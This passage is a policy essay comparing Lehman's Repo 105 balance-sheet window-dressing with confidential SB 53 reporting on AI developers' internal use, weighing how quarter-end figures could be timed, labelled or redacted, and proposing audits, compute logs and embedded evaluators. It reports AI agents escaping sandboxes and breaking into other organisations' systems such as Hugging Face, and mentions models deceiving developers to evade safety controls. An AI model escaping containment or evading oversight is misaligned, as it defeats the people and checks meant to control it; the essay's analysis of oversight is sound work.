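US companies file a Form 8-K to report certain events that are too urgent to wait for a quarterly report. Two of the form's items cover new debts and events that make existing debts fall due sooner, but they leave out short-term debt that a company takes on in the ordinary course of business. Lehman did repos every day, so these items would not have covered Repo 105. The SEC's 2010 proposal would have aligned the form's wording with its new definition of short-term borrowing.

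A regulator could write a stricter trigger, such as a duty to report any increase of more than $10 billion in a month. That would have caught the rise in Lehman's Repo 105 balance from $25.3 billion on 13 May to $50.4 billion on 30 May. But a firm can stay just under a threshold, or build up a large balance slowly and keep it there. Notices work better for single events, such as the transfer of more than $8 billion in cash to JPMorgan in Lehman's last week, though a public notice that a bank has pledged its reserves may start a run, a risk that supervisors feared in August 2008. A confidential notice to the supervisor avoids this risk but leaves investors uninformed.

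Resident examiners can ask why a firm is doing something, which they can't reliably learn from any of the reports. At Lehman the answer was easy to get. In July 2008 a colleague asked McGarvey why the firm was cutting back on Repo 105, and he replied that Repo 105 was "basically window-dressing" and that the executive committee wanted the amount halved.

The SEC and the New York Fed had staff at Lehman throughout the spring of 2008, but they did not find out that the Repo 105 balance doubled in May. Examiners are costly, and three SEC staff for each firm could not follow every desk. Examiners also depend on frank answers. In May 2008 the Reserve Bank of Australia, which Lehman had approached as a possible lender, asked why it wanted to do these trades. Anthony Jawad, who was looking for new counterparties in London, told Higgins that a colleague favoured giving a vague reason about accounting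 treatment, "which isn't a lie". He asked whether to say more if the Australians pressed for a deeper explanation, or to drop the idea, and added that the more people knew the truth, "the more dodgy it can be". A colleague replied that the trades were perfectly legal.

The Reserve Bank had asked the right question from outside Lehman, and Lehman's staff were still considering how little to tell it. An examiner inside Lehman had one advantage, the power to ask for documents. One such document was the balance sheet that Lehman compiled for its managers several times a month in the spring of 2008, which had a column headed "Repo 105/108 added back".

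## What could quarterly reports on internal AI work miss?

AI companies also compile information that outsiders seldom see, such as how many of their own AI systems they use in-house and what those systems are allowed to do. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks of this internal use. The summaries are confidential, so the public cannot judge their quality. But such reports could have the same two faults as Lehman's balance sheets, which described an untypical date and gave some borrowing a misleading label.

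An AI model is a program that learns its abilities from large amounts of data. Developers often use a new model internally before they sell it, and some models never go on sale. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a code editor, to work through a task in many steps with little supervision. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the research institute RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn that these agents can reach a developer's most sensitive code and data. Someone who took over such an agent could subtly influence the models it helps to build. Governments also worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors faster than people can check them.

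### What developers report now

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to send Cal OES, the governor's emergency office, a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their frontier models. According to the text Cal OES published, the summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets in writing.

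The law covers few companies. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and a large developer is a company that has trained one and had revenue above $500 million the year before. A catastrophic risk involves at least 50 deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or more than $1 billion of theft or damage, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovery.

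The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to see them, according to the statute's text on the legal database Counsel Stack. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly report with anonymised information about incidents, but not about the summaries. The same section of the statute requires the office to review incident reports but not the summaries. An earlier draft, which appears in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required a yearly independent audit of each large developer from 2030, but the final law has no such requirement.

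New York and Illinois have laws similar to SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, credits SB 53 with inspiring the other two. The European Union has a Code of Practice, which METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists beside the state laws in its guide for developers' staff.

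Some reporting is voluntary. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published Risk Reports in February and August 2026, and in September it published an index of how much of its research AI carries out. The International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back, began as an annual publication. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had issued an early update because the field had moved too fast for one report a year. A year later, Sarma and colleagues still found no systematic reporting on how much of their AI research developers had automated or how much computing power went to experiments that AI directs.

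California may soon require developers to report more. In 2026 agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to recommend changes to the law. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the November recommendations would make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and would shorten the deadline for incident reports to 48 hours. The recommendations have no legal force unless legislators adopt them, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

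### Figures that can change within days

Lehman could take bonds off its balance sheet for a week. An AI developer could similarly lower some of the figures a quarterly report might contain for a short time, but not a running total of past events.

| What a report could count | Could a developer lower it for a few days? | What else could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Models in internal use | Yes, by withdrawing access | Whether a model under test counts |
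| Agents running | Yes, by stopping them | Whether agents that other agents started count |
| What agents may do | Yes, by tightening permissions | Exceptions for particular teams |
| Share of computing power used for AI research | Yes, by moving chips to customers' work | What counts as research |
| Incidents so far | No | What counts as an incident, and when the developer "discovered" it |
| Training runs completed | No, but it could delay one | When a run counts as complete |
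| Code merged into the company's software | No, but it could delay merging | Whether a model or an engineer wrote it |

A developer could change what a quarter-end report shows without losing much work. If it stopped every agent for the last three days of a 91-day quarter, it would lose about 3 per cent of the quarter's agent work and could truthfully report that none were running at quarter-end. Tightening permissions instead would lose even less, because many agents could carry on with tasks that need no special access.

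A running total is harder to manipulate, because three quiet days cannot remove an incident that has already happened. But a developer can still move an event into the next period. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next large model from November 2026 to January, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article that quotes the announcement by chief executive Dario Amodei. The delay keeps the run out of any count of training runs started in 2026, although Anthropic announced it openly and Amodei said the company needed the time to improve the model's security and alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend).

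Fast growth can make a report misleading even if nobody is trying to make the figures look better. Anthropic rates its AI research work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while people supervise. Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent by August, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

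Those two figures do not show what happened in between. If the share rose in a straight line from 1 per cent, it was about 13 per cent at the end of May. If it grew by the same proportion each month, it was about 5 per cent. A report for 31 May could have been accurate in either case, but a reader still relying on it at the end of August would have underestimated Claude's share by half or more.

An average would not have helped. Claude's share rose all quarter, unlike Lehman's balance sheet, which dipped for a few days, so the last day's figure was a better guide to the present. Assuming a straight-line rise, the average share for June to August was about 20 per cent, six points below the level at the end.

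Companies can also finish training new models between reports. Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's August Risk Report assessed the models it had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out 16 weeks after that date, on 5 November, and by then at least two more models had finished training. By comparison, investors in Lehman waited 40 to 60 days for each balance sheet.

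A pause can also begin and end between reports. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a pause in internal deployment that had already ended. That week the blogger Zvi wrote in *AI #178* that OpenAI's internal models had repeatedly broken out of their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. A quarterly count of models in use would reveal such a pause only if the reporting date fell within it.

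Anthropic's published figure for safety work also covers a short period. In one week of July, about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety, which the company called a conservative estimate. There is no sign that it picked a flattering week, but one week is a poor guide to a 13-week quarter.

### Who decides what counts

Lehman also mislabeled its loans, and SB 53 leaves developers at least as much room for interpretation as the accounting standard left Lehman. The provisions that set up the summaries don't define "internal use" or "assessment". In Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, lawyers advise companies to write their own definitions of the statute's undefined terms, such as "discover", since companies have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it.

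Testing is a borderline case of internal use. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after escaping a test environment. Engadget reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI asked California in August to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models under training or evaluation. OpenAI evidently thought the law did not clearly cover this. A developer that does not regard testing as internal use could leave tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack out of its quarterly summary.

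The word "assessment" matters even more, because a developer only has to summarise the assessments it has made. It cannot easily avoid making any, since it must publish a framework explaining how it assesses risk. But it writes that framework itself, and if an assessment covers little, the summary will too.

Anthropic's reports show that a conclusion can depend heavily on evidence that a summary would leave out. METR (2026) concluded in May that the February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR thought provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and the way the questions were framed. Anthropic had also given the reviewers an internal review, some results of its monitoring for faster research, and the survey questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from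 automated R&D" section*. SB 53 does not require a summary to include any of this material.

Even a count of past incidents depends on what the developer counts as an incident. In August 2026 Anthropic's monitoring system checked more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. Another system passed about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers, or roughly 220 in the month. SB 53 may have required Anthropic to report none of these. The statute mostly limits incidents to deaths, injuries, stolen models and catastrophic harm, though it also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls. Campaigners want a lower threshold that would cover hackings like those of 2026. Most of the blocked decisions were probably trivial, but an official who saw only the legal count would not know about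 them.

Developers also decide what counts as safety work. For 14 days, Anthropic bars any new model that advances the frontier from working on future models, but it exempts safety research. Getting a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, so a developer could reasonably count that work as safety research or not.

The clearest case of a favourable description concerns a threshold that Anthropic set for itself. The company has said it will have much stronger security and monitoring in place by the time its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) recounts that in August the company told the public that progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of this statement, which gave a central estimate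 just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was "plausible" that the company had exceeded the threshold.

METR used the private report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

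Anthropic's public sentence resembles Lehman's filings in one respect. It was defensible, but it left out how close the company believed it was to the threshold. Anthropic otherwise acted quite differently. It gave the private figures to an outside reviewer and let the reviewer publish the discrepancy, whereas Lehman kept Repo 105 from its supervisors.

### Has any developer timed its work to a report?

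None of these cases shows a developer changing its activity to improve a report. Anthropic chose to publish the rise in Claude's share of its research, and METR objected to the wording about the factor of two, not to the timing.

The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because hardly anyone could have found any. Developers have been filing SB 53 summaries for less than a year, and only a few state officials are allowed to read them. By contrast, economists studying banks had daily trade records, and Valukas had Lehman's e-mails. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for 11 weeks, but it was there to measure how fast the company's models were improving.

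### Where the comparison with Lehman weakens

Lehman measured its assets in dollars, so outsiders could correct its figures once they knew about Repo 105. AI research has no agreed unit of measurement. Engineers at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR estimates that, on tasks with clear instructions, Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

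That estimate also depends on which models the analyst includes. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that adding the unreleased models raises the measured acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR got 1.4 when it included other developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). These figures may all be correct answers to different questions, and no accounting standard specifies which one a company should publish. Valukas's advisers could add the missing repos back to Lehman's leverage ratio, but nobody could restate Claude's 26 per cent in that way because there is no standard method for deciding which tasks an AI led. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and the risk of using AI to rate work done by AI.

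Every Repo 105 also had a bank on the other side with its own record of the trade, but an experiment that an agent runs inside a company has no counterparty. A cloud provider might confirm how many chips the developer used, but probably not whether they were training a new model or answering customers' questions. The developer's own records may make up for some of this. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at once on its most-used internal platform in August, and it says that every action they take passes through its monitoring system. An inspector with access to those logs would have a fuller record than Lehman's supervisors had.

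Lehman shrank its balance sheet because investors and rating agencies would see it. A confidential summary has no such audience, so a developer has less reason to make it look good, but no analyst can question it either. Anthropic is beginning to face an outside audience, having held its initial public offering on 19 November 2026, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. Shortly before METR's assessment came out, Anthropic told prospective investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress, as quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. It reported in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold, according to Rodriguez. As a listed company, Anthropic will have to file quarterly reports with the SEC, under the kind of disclosure rules that Valukas applied to Lehman.

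The motives also differ, because Lehman always wanted its leverage to look lower, whereas a developer may want investors to see a high level of automation, as a sign of productivity, and regulators to see a low one. These two motives partly cancel out if the developer publishes a single figure for both audiences, but not if it gives the state a confidential summary and investors a sales pitch.

Developers would have more reason to understate a figure if it had legal consequences. California's advisers want the state to have the power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). A developer near a cap would have a reason to stop some of its agents for the last week of a quarter, much as a bank just below a capital threshold has a reason to shrink its balance sheet briefly.

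### Designs that would make timing harder

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes that developers log every job that runs on their chips, classify it and publish the totals every two weeks. This would almost completely solve the timing problem, because each report would cover the whole fortnight and a few quiet days would make little difference. In one of its examples, research to make models more capable takes 64 per cent of the computing power, serving customers 19 per cent and other research 4 per cent, with the rest divided among safeguards, idle chips and data used for training.

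Dean and Larsen acknowledge that classification is the weak point. They say capabilities research is hard to define precisely, and two of the abuses that worry them most are mislabelling it and moving it to computers outside the reporting system. Under their proposal, an outside auditor would check each report, and developers would describe a random sample of perhaps 30 "non-capabilities" projects, chosen in proportion to the computing power they used.

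A sample of 30 would be fairly effective against large-scale mislabelling. If a tenth of the computing power in the category really went to capabilities research, the chance of at least one such project appearing in the sample would be 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 per cent. If only a fiftieth were mislabelled, the chance would fall to about 45 per cent. The auditor would also have to recognise from its description that the project was capabilities research. Dean and Larsen think that further measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent, even if developers tried hard to cheat.

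They suggest including the disclosures in the SB 53 framework at first and later moving them to a channel with real legal liability, such as financial filings. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to be required to provide the summaries.

Quarterly reports on agents could give the count on the last day, the daily average and the peak. For permissions, inspectors most need the peak, which is the widest access any agent had during the quarter. An agent with access to critical systems can do serious damage in a single day.

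Regulators need a notice of each new model, because a quarterly report would usually come too late. METR based part of its analysis on the day each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, and a regulator could require developers to report that date as it happens. If a model finishes training on a random day, the chance that its 14-day wait includes the end of a quarter is about 15 per cent. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would raise the chance to between 66 and 99 per cent. Regulators would then usually hear about a model before it began to help build the next one.

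Inspectors inside the company could ask questions that aren't on any reporting form. METR's work at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff, roughly as many people as the SEC assigned to each investment bank. METR held about 15 interviews and got more access than it had expected, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models. Anthropic has separately promised to accept embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has taken on what Zvi calls "somewhat embedded evaluators".

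Evaluators who need a developer's invitation depend on its goodwill. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. California's advisers suggest that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to developers. Governor Newsom's order gives officials until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for independent verifiers and until 1 December 2027 to complete the main work on a register of AI auditors, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

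### Burden and secrecy

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues support giving government and the public a clearer view of automated research. But they say any rule should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the dangers turn out to be unlikely, and should not put cautious developers at a disadvantage. Counting agents would easily pass this test, since companies that monitor their agents already have the data. Classifying every job by its purpose would cost much more and lead to more disputes. SB 53's rules on internal use exempt companies with revenue of $500 million or less.

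*Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee, warns that worry about recursive self-improvement will lead to policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous. Reporting alone would not prevent such use, but the objection is stronger if officials use the reported figures to cap it, because the figures can't yet distinguish between an AI that helps researchers and one that replaces them.

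Secrecy is the more serious objection. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about.

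His argument is convincing for research methods, but much less so for totals. Anthropic has already published the number of its agents, the share of research that Claude leads and the rate at which its monitor blocks decisions, apparently without showing rivals how to copy its work. Some sceptics also rejected METR's findings partly because the redactions kept them from seeing the evidence.

Regulators could see more than the public does. California's advisers want independent verifiers to give the state their findings without redactions. But officials also need to be able to act on what they read, and the SEC and the New York Fed knew Lehman's public liquidity figure was too high and did not correct it. The section of SB 53 on confidential filings expressly allows California officials to pass incident reports to the legislature or the federal government, but not the summaries of internal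 use.
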